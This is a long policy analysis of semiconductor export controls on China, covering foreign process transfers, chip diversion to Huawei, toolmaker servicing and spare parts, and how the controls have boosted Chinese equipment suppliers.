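STMicroelectronics (ST) transferred its 40-nanometre process to Hua Hong instead of redesigning its chips for Hua Hong's existing process. It uses the same masks in Wuxi as at its French plant in Crolles, so customers can switch between chips from either site. ST says the design, technology and quality standards are identical. Volume production began in March 2026, according to TrendForce, a few months later than ST had planned. ST expects to add two more product families by the end of 2026, one of which can be used in the optical modules that connect data-centre equipment.

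ST said it relied heavily on encrypted files to protect its technology. It also planned to test finished chips at a separate site under its own control, using routines developed elsewhere. The transfer excluded ST's newer 28- and 18-nanometre processes. An ST executive said Hua Hong already had a comparable 40-nanometre process with built-in memory, so ST was not speeding up Hua Hong's progress.

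ST has an interest in making that argument, but the argument is at least partly right. Hua Hong did not need ST to reach 40 nanometres. Encryption can hide the layout of a chip from the fab's staff, but the engineers who keep the line stable probably have to know most of the process settings. They can compare ST's methods with their own and see which produce fewer faulty chips. They will also learn from ST's quality checks what a leading supplier to industry expects. There are no public figures on Hua Hong's yields before and after the transfer that would show how much this has helped.

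The orders are a more certain gain for Hua Hong. It had 2.5 percent of the world market for contract chipmaking at the end of 2025, about half SMIC's share, according to TrendForce. ST hopes to increase its number of Chinese customers by 50 percent over five years. Some of the income from the orders could support the wider Hua Hong group, whose subsidiary Huali is developing 7-nanometre chips. No public evidence connects ST's process to Huali's work, and a 40-nanometre process would be of little direct use there.

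ST and Sanan divided the work at their Chongqing joint venture so that each would keep its main secrets. The venture uses ST's process and sells only to ST, according to STMicroelectronics' 2023 announcement. Sanan makes the bare wafers, called substrates, by its own method in a separate factory that it wholly owns. The partners expected the venture to cost about $3.2 billion, funded by both companies, loans and local government support. Sanan holds 51 percent of the venture, according to Evertiq's *STM-Sanan’s 8-Inch SiC wafer fab in China to start production soon*.

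TrendForce's *Sanan-STMicroelectronics SiC Device Fab Goes Online* (2025) reported that the fab opened in February 2025, and by March 2026 Yicai described the project as in mass production. Sanan has so gained a guaranteed customer for its substrates, of which it planned to be able to make 480,000 a year. Its staff at the venture are learning to run ST's process on 8-inch wafers, which each yield more chips than the older 6-inch wafers.

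Sanan also has its own chip line in Hunan province, where spillover from the venture might appear. The company brought an 8-inch line into operation there in August 2025, six months after the venture opened and less than a year after construction began, according to LEDinside's *San’an Announced 8-inch SiC Chip Production Line Commissioning Completed* (2025). The timing is consistent with a transfer of know-how from ST, but Sanan could already process 16,000 6-inch wafers a month at the site, which would also explain the quick start. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether engineers moved from Chongqing to Hunan and whether the two lines share any methods.

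Control of the venture could also change. Yicai reported in March 2026 that Sanan's parent group was looking for investors to help with its debts, and that a court had frozen the group's 29.47 percent stake in Sanan. A new owner of that stake could gain influence over a plant running ST's process without ST having chosen it as a partner.

### Where a contract ends and diversion begins

TSMC's work for the Chinese designer Sophgo looked like ordinary contract manufacturing. Sophgo ordered a chip, TSMC made it in Taiwan, and no process know-how went to China. In October 2024, analysts who took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors found a TSMC-made chip that matched the one made for Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the American and Taiwanese authorities. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

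This order differed from an ordinary one only in the identity of the real customer. The factory would have used the same masks, machines and wafers for either, which makes it hard for a fab to tell such orders apart. The fab knows who signed the contract and what the chip looks like, but often not where the finished product will go. A very large AI processor ordered by a small company with no obvious market for it should raise suspicion, and a design that closely resembles a restricted company's earlier products should raise more. But a fab that makes thousands of products cannot investigate every customer's customers, and chip designers do not like to reveal them.

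The United States responded by ordering TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips to Chinese customers, and BIS later adopted its presumption about advanced chips from unapproved designers. As a result, honest Chinese designers can no longer place some orders that they once could.

Huawei's benefit also differed from Nexchip's and Hua Hong's. Huawei received finished processors that SMIC would have struggled to make in the same numbers, and could use them in AI systems immediately, but Chinese fabs learned little from them. When the supply stopped, Huawei kept the processors it had but could not get more by the same route, whereas Nexchip's engineers can still use what Powerchip taught them.

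### What economists have measured

The chip cases leave open how much Chinese firms gain beyond what they would have achieved alone. Studies of joint ventures in other industries can help answer this, and three groups of economists have tried to measure the gain in different ways.

*Quid Pro Quo* (Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott, 2015) presents a mathematical model of the world economy. In the model, a company invests in technology that it can use in many countries at once, such as the design of a car. To enter China, it must give a local partner part of the rights to use that technology there. Larger transfers make entry less attractive, so the paper uses actual foreign investment to estimate how much technology China demanded. It then compares the results with a run of the model without the transfer requirement.

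By 2010, they estimated, more than half of all the technology owned by Chinese firms had come from foreign firms. They also estimated that the policy had reduced the stock of knowledge in advanced countries by about 5 percent, because companies expected to earn less from new inventions and so invested less in them. In their model, they assumed that technology changes hands and inferred the amount from investment flows, without observing the transfers. The estimates cover the whole economy.

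The paper also examines patents owned jointly by Chinese and foreign firms. In nearly every case, the invention either had no linked patent abroad or had one held by the foreign partner alone. Foreign companies thus let their partners use the technology in China but kept the rights elsewhere for themselves. This protects a carmaker well, because its partner cannot sell the same car in America. It matters much less for export controls, because a Chinese fab allowed to use a process only in China can still supply Chinese AI companies and the Chinese military.

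*International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) uses government records of individual firms to study every international joint venture in China from 1998 to 2007, about a quarter of all those in the world. It found that foreign investors choose Chinese partners that are already larger, more productive and more innovative than average. Simply comparing these partners with other firms would therefore overstate the effect of joint ventures, so the study compared how firms changed after a venture began with how similar firms without one changed over the same years.

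The Chinese partners still gained in productivity and technology, and so did other Chinese firms in the same industry. The gains to other firms grew after China joined the WTO, which the authors attribute to foreign companies' greater confidence in the rules. An early version of the paper, *International Joint Ventures and Internal versus External Technology Transfer*, estimated that spillovers from joint ventures were perhaps twice those from wholly foreign-owned investment. It also found larger effects when the foreign partner was American than when it came from Japan, Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan.

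*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick, Cao and Li, 2020) studies cars, where the local-partner rule was explicit. It uses owner surveys by the research firm J.D. Power that rate each model on many aspects, such as the engine and the interior. A Chinese carmaker might improve on every aspect simply because it is well run, so the paper looks at the pattern of strengths within each model. For example, a foreign firm's joint-venture cars might have excellent engines and mediocre interiors. If the Chinese partner's own cars develop the same pattern, and those of unconnected Chinese carmakers do not, the partner has probably learned from the venture.

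The ownership link had a modest effect, explaining 8.3 percent of the quality improvement in the partners' own models between 2001 and 2014. The rest came from other sources, including learning open to every Chinese carmaker. Shared suppliers and workers who changed jobs were important channels for knowledge, and neither requires a joint venture.

The studies seem to disagree about how much joint ventures matter because they measure different things. Bai and colleagues measure what a Chinese partner learns beyond what an unconnected Chinese firm learns. If neighbouring firms also learn from a joint venture, Jiang and colleagues count that as a spillover, but the 8.3 percent figure from Bai and colleagues excludes it. That figure is therefore a poor estimate of China's total gain from foreign carmakers, but a better guide to what it gained by insisting on shared ownership.

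Hua Hong and Sanan were already strong when ST chose them as partners, so their later success is weak evidence that ST strengthened them. The contribution of foreign partners is easier to see at Nexchip and Jinhua, which were new companies. The car study suggests that much of the learning would continue under a ban on joint ventures, as long as foreign plants kept training local staff and buying from local suppliers.

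The figures themselves probably do not apply to chipmaking. An engineer can learn a lot by taking apart a competitor's car, but much less from a finished chip about the process settings used to make it. Working beside experienced people may therefore matter more in chipmaking than in carmaking, and the share owed to a partner could be higher than 8.3 percent. However, a Chinese chipmaker may know how to run a process but lack the equipment for it, an obstacle Chinese carmakers rarely faced. The data also all predate the 2022 controls, and foreign chipmakers now have more reason to withhold their newer processes, as ST did with Hua Hong.

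## Servicing, spare parts and components for chipmaking tools

A Chinese fab that owns a foreign machine still depends on the company that made it. The machine needs adjustment, repairs and new parts for as long as it runs, and the maker's own engineers usually do the work. Chinese toolmakers also depend on foreign firms, because they build their machines partly from imported components. Export controls limit servicing and the sale of parts and components much less than sales of new advanced tools.

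### The machines already in China

An October 2025 investigation by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese chipmakers spent $38 billion on machines and services from the five leading toolmakers in 2024. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and made up 39 percent of the five companies' worldwide revenue.

China provided 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024, 42 percent of Lam Research's, 41 percent of KLA's, and 36 percent of both ASML's and Applied Materials', according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025).

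These sales were lawful. The committee did not allege that they broke American, Dutch or Japanese law, though it did not look for violations. Some of the toolmakers told the committee that 2023 and 2024 were unusual years because customers elsewhere had cut their spending, so the toolmakers shipped delayed Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022. ASML's dependence on China has since fallen. The company expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

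For advanced chips, the most important of these purchases were immersion DUV machines, which hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China bought 26 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022 and 70 percent in 2024. After the Dutch government restricted the newest models in late 2023, Chinese fabs nearly tripled their orders for an older one, the NXT:1980i, which can still make 7-nanometre chips through multipatterning.

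*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), a pseudonymous article by an engineer with 30 years in lithography, reports that about 350 immersion machines, worth more than $25 billion, now operate in China. Governments can stop further shipments, but these machines will keep making chips as long as someone maintains them.

### What a service contract provides

ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at Chinese fabs, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. These field engineers do preventive maintenance, calibrate machines and replace parts. The work is nearly constant because fabs run day and night and lose money whenever a machine is idle.

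Calibration matters most in lithography, because each new layer of a chip has to line up with the layers beneath it. Engineers call the remaining error "overlay", and ASML's best immersion machines keep it to about 2.5 nanometres. Wear, heat and vibration gradually make it worse, so engineers print test patterns, measure how far they have shifted and correct the machine. Chinese fabs need this calibration more than most because they use multipatterning, which requires extra exposures, each of which can add to the error.

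Some parts wear out in normal use, including the excimer laser that produces a DUV machine's light. At least one ASML engineer has to be there to replace the laser, which comes from either Cymer, which ASML owns, or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. In etching machines, the plasma slowly wears away various parts.

The toolmaker also supplies software updates, which fix faults and sometimes make the machine faster or more accurate. Its engineers advise the fab on its manufacturing process. An engineer who has seen the same defect at three other fabs may identify the cause within an hour, while the fab's own staff might need weeks of experiments. Training courses pass some of this know-how on to the fab's staff.

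Better servicing and parts can raise a fab's output without any new machines. Suppose a lithography machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time. It makes 3,840 exposures a day. If better maintenance keeps it running 90 percent of the time, it makes 4,320, or 12.5 percent more. If better calibration also raises the share of working chips from 50 to 55 percent, the fab gets almost 24 percent more working chips from the same machine, provided the rest of the production line can keep up.

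Dutch rules allow ASML to keep its machines in China running but not to make upgrades that raise their performance beyond narrow limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. Maintenance and upgrades are hard to tell apart in practice. Depending on the version, a new wafer stage, the platform that moves the wafer under the lens, may restore a worn machine to its original accuracy or make it more accurate than it was when new.

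Chinese fabs have found other people to do the work that ASML is not allowed to do. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that SMIC and other fabs bought stages, optical parts and sensors on the secondary market, some of them from machines dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed them. A small improvement in overlay can save many chips when a wafer has dozens of layers, although these upgrades cannot turn a DUV machine into an EUV one.

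### Why American engineers left and others stayed

The 2022 US ban on servicing by Americans ended remote and on-site support at advanced Chinese fabs, according to McGuire, but the Dutch and Japanese governments have largely not restricted servicing. As a result, Tokyo Electron engineers can still adjust etching machines at SMIC's most advanced fab, but Lam engineers cannot.

According to TrendForce, ASML's chief financial officer confirmed in July 2024 that the company still had employees in its Chinese customers' fabs. ASML also has a repair centre in Beijing, one of seven it highlighted in its 2024 annual report. News reports in 2025 described plans for a major upgrade there.

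US rules still apply to some of ASML's service work because some of its parts and technology come from the United States. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for US licences that named its Chinese repair subsidiaries together with SwaySure or SiEn, two chipmakers that the House Select Committee on the CCP links to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications that the committee saw. But most of ASML's shipments from the Netherlands don't need a US licence, so it could probably still do much of the work.

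McGuire believes that tools and maintenance from allied countries helped SMIC South, the fab with China's largest 7-nanometre line, keep running, expand and improve its yields after it lost access to American technology. He does not separate the effect of servicing from that of new machines. Servicing alone could explain why the older machines kept working, but a fab also needs more equipment to expand.

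The difference in rules has also moved business from American companies to their competitors. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies already under US restrictions fell by 56 percent, to $786 million, according to the House committee. ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to these companies, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. ASML has no American rival in lithography, but Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied. It can offer a restricted fab a machine and the engineers to maintain it, which gives the fab good reason to choose Tokyo Electron again.

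The MATCH Act would push the Netherlands and Japan to ban such servicing too, which Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

### Foreign components in Chinese-made tools

Foreign firms also help Chinese chipmaking by selling components to Chinese toolmakers. An etching machine needs a generator to turn gas into plasma, pumps to maintain a vacuum, and valves to control the flow of gas. Toolmakers around the world often buy half or more of these parts from other companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Naura and AMEC, two of China's largest toolmakers, can therefore compete in etching without mastering every part of the machine.

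The United States blocks component sales to most of the major Chinese toolmakers by putting them on the Entity List. Allied governments restrict only components specially designed for tools under their China-wide export controls. McGuire calls this a significant loophole, because Japan and the United States are the two largest component suppliers and toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from several vendors. If an American company can no longer sell a power generator to a Chinese toolmaker, a Japanese company may be able to supply a similar one.

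The toolmaker then sells the finished machine to a Chinese fab. The Japanese supplier has no contract with the fab and may not know which one bought the machine. The fab could be one that the supplier's government would not allow to buy certain foreign tools.

Chinese toolmakers have been winning business in this way, though more in some types of machine than others. Domestic equipment made up 35 percent of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The share was above 40 percent for etching and deposition, 25 percent for measurement, and 18 percent for lithography, where most of the domestic machines were for older chips and packaging.

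These figures probably overstate China's independence, because a machine assembled in China can count as domestic even if many of its parts are foreign. If AMEC sold an etching machine for $2 million after spending $600,000 on Japanese and American components, the fab would record a $2 million domestic purchase, although 30 percent of the price had gone to foreign suppliers. The actual foreign share for Naura's and AMEC's machines is hard to establish. It can't be derived from the House committee's figure of "half or more", which covers all bought-in parts, including those from suppliers in the toolmaker's own country.

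Some parts also matter more than their share of a machine's price suggests. A machine missing a $20,000 valve may be as useless as one missing its $200,000 generator. A part's importance depends on how quickly the toolmaker could find a replacement that works as well. According to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, an executive at a Taiwanese tool company told Nikkei that Chinese versions of every foreign tool, material and component now exist, although they may be less durable and reliable. A Chinese toolmaker can still build a machine with a less reliable pump, but the fab will lose more production to breakdowns.

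Components for lithography machines are the hardest to replace. Potkin (2026) reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, has begun making immersion DUV machines. It planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Tom's Hardware attributes the low output in 2026 to supplier delays. Many critical components still come from Japan, so a Japanese export ban on them could hold back China's main attempt to replace ASML.

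The lenses may be the most difficult part. They consist of rare crystals, and a flaw the size of a bacterium would spoil the image, according to McGuire. ASML relies on a single supplier, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that it could not stay in business for long without Zeiss. Chinese toolmakers have no source of lenses of comparable quality and have been looking for workarounds, which are less efficient.

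| Component | What it does | Foreign source | Chinese alternative | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenses and other optics | Focus the pattern onto the wafer | Carl Zeiss SMT, which supplies ASML | ZETOP, an affiliate of SiCarrier, makes optical equipment, but Chinese optics lag behind | House Select Committee on the CCP |
| Excimer laser | Produces the light | Cymer and Gigaphoton | RSLaser of Beijing could take over some supply | ChinaTalk |
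| Wafer stage | Moves the wafer under the lens | ASML, for its own machines | Fabs buy used or unofficial replacements | Tom's Hardware |

### Whether advanced fabs would stop within a year

Some experts think that the allied tools in China's advanced fabs would all be inoperable within a year of losing foreign service, according to ChinaTalk. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* similarly suggested that SMIC's best DUV machines might fail by 2025 without maintenance and spare parts. ASML kept servicing machines in China, so that forecast was never tested. McGuire predicts, more cautiously, that China's advanced production would probably degrade.

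SMIC and YMTC lost official service for their American etching, deposition and inspection machines when American toolmakers withdrew in 2022, and four years later both are still making advanced chips. This is some evidence that a general shutdown within a year is unlikely. However, both companies reportedly kept buying American equipment through intermediaries, and they could turn to Japanese and Chinese suppliers. They would have far fewer options if ASML left.

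Many of the people who service the tools would stay in China. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit field engineers locally and that toolmakers commonly use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. A fab could hire these engineers directly, probably at higher pay, and they would already know the machines and often the fab itself.

Former ASML engineers in China would be less useful without the company's support. ASML sends specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere for some of the harder jobs, and they would no longer come. The former engineers would also lose access to ASML's new software, its stock of parts and colleagues who have seen a rare fault before. US rules are another obstacle, since ASML's job advertisements for field engineers mention technology controlled under them, but BIS could hardly enforce them inside a Chinese fab.

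Spare parts would probably run short before skilled people did. Fabs can stockpile parts, buy them from unofficial vendors or, as an executive told Nikkei, take consumable parts from one machine to repair another. If Chinese fabs stripped 35 of their 350 immersion machines, they would have one set of spares for every nine machines still running. For a sensor that rarely fails, those spares could last for years. Lasers from the stripped machines would help much less because they would already be partly worn out.

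ChinaTalk points out that nobody knows how the supply of lasers would work under a servicing ban. Cymer and Gigaphoton might still be allowed to deliver them even if ASML's engineers could not install them. If not, RSLaser might fill some of the gap. A ban on engineers alone would do much less damage than one that also blocked parts.

Etching and deposition machines would cause fewer problems because Chinese versions already come close to what advanced chips require. The Chinese machines may process fewer wafers an hour, though, and Chinese toolmakers could not replace every Tokyo Electron machine at once. A fab could use its remaining foreign machines for the most difficult steps and buy Chinese ones for the rest.

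It has no such choice in lithography. Even if Aishengna reached its target of 20 machines a year, it would need more than 17 years to replace the 350 already in China. Its machines also still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. Repairs are riskier too. A modern immersion machine has two wafer stages that move at high speed with an accuracy finer than a nanometre, and a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times warned that removing one without factory calibration could do harm.

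Without servicing and new parts, the machines would probably lose accuracy well before they stopped working. Yields would fall first at 7 nanometres, where multipatterning leaves little room for alignment errors. A machine too inaccurate to make 7-nanometre processors might still make 28-nanometre chips for cars. China's output of AI processors could therefore fall sharply within a year or two even if no fab closed, but the timing would depend on how many parts the fabs had stored, which outsiders do not know.

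A complete withdrawal would also carry a risk. @lithos_graphein argues that it would leave Aishengna free to service ASML's machines, take them apart and study their data, and that the data would help the company more than the parts would. But the article also says that even the fabs cannot see this data now, so Aishengna would first have to get past ASML's protections. Hardware alone is not enough either. Chinese engineers have reportedly built an EUV prototype around a Cymer light source, but it has not yet made a chip.

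Some supporters of a servicing ban acknowledge this risk. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants to stop allied servicing at advanced fabs, but it suggested that BIS could license servicing that protects the integrity of controlled machines, such as some lithography machines. Under such a licence, ASML's engineers might keep a machine sealed and under their control without helping the fab get better results from it. Someone would have to decide which repairs protect the machine and which improve its results, and many would benefit the fab either way.

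## How cutting ties can help Chinese suppliers

A foreign company that stops supplying Chinese fabs takes its machines and know-how with it, but it also leaves its customers to Chinese competitors. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, gained in this way when restrictions stopped the American company Lam Research from servicing some of its etching machines in China. When the chucks that hold the wafer during processing wore out, Naura developed replacements, according to sources in the Reuters report *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (Daily Sabah, 2025). The fabs kept the machines running, and Naura learned to make a part that Lam would normally have supplied.

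### How a local supplier gets its chance

A fab has little reason to try an unproven machine while it can buy a better one. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC used to prefer American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance", but that this changed when the 2023 restrictions left fabs with no choice.

Suppose a foreign etching machine processes 100 wafers an hour and ruins 2 percent of them, while a Chinese one processes 60 and ruins 5 percent. The fab gets 98 good wafers an hour from the first and 57 from the second, so it buys the foreign machine. If the foreign supplier leaves, the fab has to choose between 57 good wafers an hour and none. Once the Chinese machine is running day and night on real products, the toolmaker's engineers find faults that never appeared in their workshop. After two years the machine might process 85 wafers an hour and ruin 3 percent,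 leaving about 82 good ones. If it also costs a quarter less than the foreign machine, the fab may keep buying it even if the foreign supplier comes back.

Fear of being cut off can have the same effect. American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* reports that by early 2024 nearly all the leading Chinese chipmakers were testing domestic tools, even for lines where they could still buy Western ones. They planned to start at 40 nanometres, then move to 28, 14 and eventually 7. By December 2025, Naura's etching tools were in use at 14 nanometres and SMIC was testing them on a 7-nanometre line, according to Reuters' sources.

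The controls hurt Chinese chipmakers at first. YMTC laid off about a tenth of its workforce in early 2023, and SMIC warned that trouble getting key equipment could delay mass production at a new $7.6 billion plant by three to six months, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. So the same controls can weaken Chinese chipmakers and strengthen Chinese toolmakers, at least for a few years.

### Where substitution stalls

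Orders help a supplier that is fairly close to making a usable product. They help much less in lithography, where ASML's lead comes from decades of work with specialised suppliers. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a state-run company, announced in 2023 that it would soon deliver a machine for 28-nanometre chips. Yet Aishengna began making its immersion DUV machines only in 2026, and it was the first Chinese company to do so, according to The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*.

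Chinese lithography suppliers had willing buyers. State-affiliated organisations placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, according to Daily Sabah, but these were worth only 850 million yuan, or about $120 million. The average order was less than $300,000, while ASML's immersion machines in China cost roughly $70 million each, so most of the money must have gone on parts or much simpler machines.

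Substitution can also stall when the local supplier itself needs restricted inputs. The American controls of October 2022 covered components for Chinese toolmakers as well as finished tools, to stop those toolmakers from replacing foreign competitors. The component controls have been weaker in practice than on paper because Japanese suppliers can still sell many components.

Chinese toolmakers also depend on the foreign machines used alongside their own. SMIC relies on multipatterning at 7 nanometres, so its etching and deposition tools have to work closely with the lithography machine. Naura can only test an etching tool at 7 nanometres because SMIC has ASML machines to print the wafers. If those machines stopped, SMIC would lose production and Naura would no longer have its best place to test and improve its tools.

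Even if Chinese suppliers successfully replace foreign ones, China can end up with much less computing power than it could have bought. The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. But *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. Chinese companies can win a large share of their home market while the total supply of computing power there falls further behind. They are also gaining share partly because Beijing has discouraged purchases of the Nvidia chips that Washington now allows.

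### What share of tools is Chinese

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown quickly but unevenly since the controls began. They do best in cleaning and in removing used photoresist, a market that Japanese firms once dominated.

| Tools | Chinese share of the Chinese market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All types, before the controls tightened | 10 to 15 percent | CSIS |
| All types, 2024 | 25 percent | CSIS |
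| All types, 2025 | 35 percent | CSIS |
| Cleaning and photoresist removal, 2025 | About 50 percent | Daily Sabah |
| Etching and deposition, 2025 | About 40 percent | CSIS |
| Measurement, 2025 | 25 percent | Tom's Hardware |
| Lithography, 2025 | 18 percent | Tom's Hardware |

Other estimates are much lower. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* puts China's self-sufficiency in chip equipment at 13.6 percent in 2024, close to McGuire's 14 percent for 2023. A jump from there to 35 percent in one year is hard to believe, so the estimates probably cover different things. Some may include simple machines for packaging or solar cells, or tools that foreign companies assembled in China.

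Chinese toolmakers' market share can also rise because the market shrinks. Chinese fabs bought unusually large amounts of foreign equipment in 2023 and 2024, partly to stockpile it. Suppose they spent $50 billion on tools in one year, a quarter of it on Chinese ones, and $40 billion the next year, 35 percent of it on Chinese ones. The Chinese share would rise by ten percentage points, but Chinese toolmakers' sales would grow by only 12 percent, from $12.5 billion to $14 billion. In the first half of 2025, Naura's revenue actually rose by 30 percent and AMEC's by 44 percent, so falling imports cannot be the only cause of the higher share.

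Most of these sales are probably for older processes. CSIS reports that Naura supplies SMIC's 28-nanometre production with 60 percent of its oxidation and diffusion furnaces, which heat wafers to grow or alter layers. Naura may not be able to supply the same share at 7 nanometres.

Three people told Reuters in December 2025 that to get the Chinese government's approval to build or expand a plant, chipmakers must show through their procurement tenders that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese. They said officials usually reject applications that fall short, would prefer a share well above half, and eventually want plants to use no foreign tools. The government has not published the rule.

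Officials relax the requirement where Chinese tools are not yet available, mainly on advanced lines. Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* identifies these waivers and the shortage of Chinese lithography machines as the main limits on the rule. On mature lines, the rule could greatly affect other types of tool. A new fab with a $1 billion equipment budget might need $400 million of foreign lithography and measurement tools. To reach half by value, it would have to spend $500 million of the remaining $600 million, or over 80 percent, on Chinese machines. That is about twice the present Chinese share in etching and deposition. Lam and Tokyo Electron could lose those orders even where their governments would allow the sale.

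### What began before 2022

China was trying to replace foreign chip suppliers long before the export controls. Its government launched its largest support programme in 2014 and 2015, and has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into the industry, according to CSIS. The government aimed for domestic production to meet 70 percent of China's chip demand by 2025, but it reached about 30 percent. Chinese suppliers of chipmaking tools still had only a small share of the market in 2021, because few fabs wanted their products.

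American Affairs argues that the 70 percent goal was never a serious plan and that Chinese chip companies mostly ignored it until 2023. CSIS takes the programme more seriously, but both agree that government money had not persuaded the fabs to buy Chinese tools. The controls gave them a commercial reason to do so.

This change was partly under way before October 2022. The United States had restricted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, and Huawei responded by investing in companies across the chip supply chain. Some of the tools that fabs adopted after 2022 must also have come from research that began earlier. CSIS attributes the change to the controls but acknowledges that comprehensive data do not exist.

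The best evidence for that view is the timing. After seven years of heavy subsidy, the Chinese share of the tool market was still 10 to 15 percent, but it rose to 35 percent within about three years of the 2022 controls. Some of that rise would have happened anyway as Chinese tools improved, and the domestic-tool requirement now adds to it. Beijing might have imposed such a requirement without American controls, but fabs would have had much better grounds for resisting it.

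### A test from 2007

An earlier American rule provides a cleaner comparison. In 2007 BIS restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. After public comments and a review, BIS dropped 18 of the 77 product categories on its draft list. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. If the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way, the difference between them after 2007 is the effect of the rule.

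Firms that had relied on the controlled products raised their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent relative to other firms. Many of the new patents were unrelated to those products, which suggests that some firms redesigned their products or moved into other lines of business. These firms' Chinese suppliers of the controlled products more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies, but their other patenting did not rise significantly.

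This is good evidence that cutting off a foreign supplier can push its Chinese competitors to do more research. It is weaker evidence that they caught up, since a patent application does not show that a product works or that anyone bought it. The two groups of products also differed from the start, because BIS based its choice of which ones to drop partly on their military importance.

Suppliers in other countries did not make up for the lost American supply. The affected firms' total imports of the controlled goods fell by 55 percent. One likely reason is that BIS considered whether a product was available elsewhere when it decided what to drop from the list, so the products that remained were harder to replace.

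### American losses and third-country gains

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied the more recent controls, focusing mainly on the American sellers. They identified all 732 Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two related BIS lists, and used a database of business relationships to find their American suppliers. They compared these suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer. The comparison ran from three years before a customer's listing to three years after.

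American suppliers cut more ties than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would be listed next or would pass goods on. They also took on fewer new Chinese customers. The paper reports a drop of 60 to 68 percent, but its coefficients imply about 38 to 41 percent. A Chinese company that has never faced a restriction may therefore lose its American supplier too, which gives Chinese suppliers more opportunity to win its business.

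The suppliers did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the business they lost. Their revenue fell by about 9 percent and their employment by 7 percent relative to similar firms. In the 20 trading days after a listing, their share prices fell by an average of 2.5 percent beyond what market movements would explain. Crosignani and colleagues multiply the average loss of $857 million by 156 suppliers to get a total of about $130 billion. This total measures investors' expected losses, not lost sales.

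The listed Chinese firms ended up with about as many suppliers as before, but more of them were Chinese. They formed roughly 50 to 60 percent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than comparable firms, and the Chinese share of their suppliers rose by about a third. A firm with fifteen suppliers, six of them Chinese, would have ended up with about eight Chinese ones. The data don't measure the quality of the goods, so a weak local substitute counts as much as a good one. The data also cover many industries, and telecoms and transport equipment are prominent among the listed firms. Only a few listed firms have enough data to study.

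Revenue also rose at firms in allied countries that already supplied the listed Chinese companies, by 14 to 17 percent relative to similar firms. Their profits did not rise significantly. The figures cover total revenue, so they do not prove that the extra sales were to China. But Crosignani and colleagues point to ASML, whose sales to Chinese fabs grew while American toolmakers faced restrictions.

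When a company from an allied country takes over an American firm's sales to a Chinese fab, the fab still gets a good machine and a Chinese toolmaker misses an order. If the allies then adopt the same controls, the fab loses access to that machine and may buy from Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, instead. Closing the gap between American and allied rules therefore holds back Chinese chipmakers more in the short run, but it also gives Chinese toolmakers more customers. An analysis by the MIT Center for International Studies argues that Washington cannot slow China substantially without the allies, but their cooperation is difficult to maintain. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Western Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc, found that the list of controlled goods grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged allies to defect.

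### Whether sales keep China dependent

Researchers and officials disagree about how to respond to this evidence. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a Washington think tank, argues that American chip companies need global sales to fund research and that blocking those sales speeds up China's drive for self-sufficiency. ASML has also called the proposed limits on its sales counterproductive. René Haas, the head of the British chip-design company Arm, similarly said that controls force "other ecosystems to grow up".

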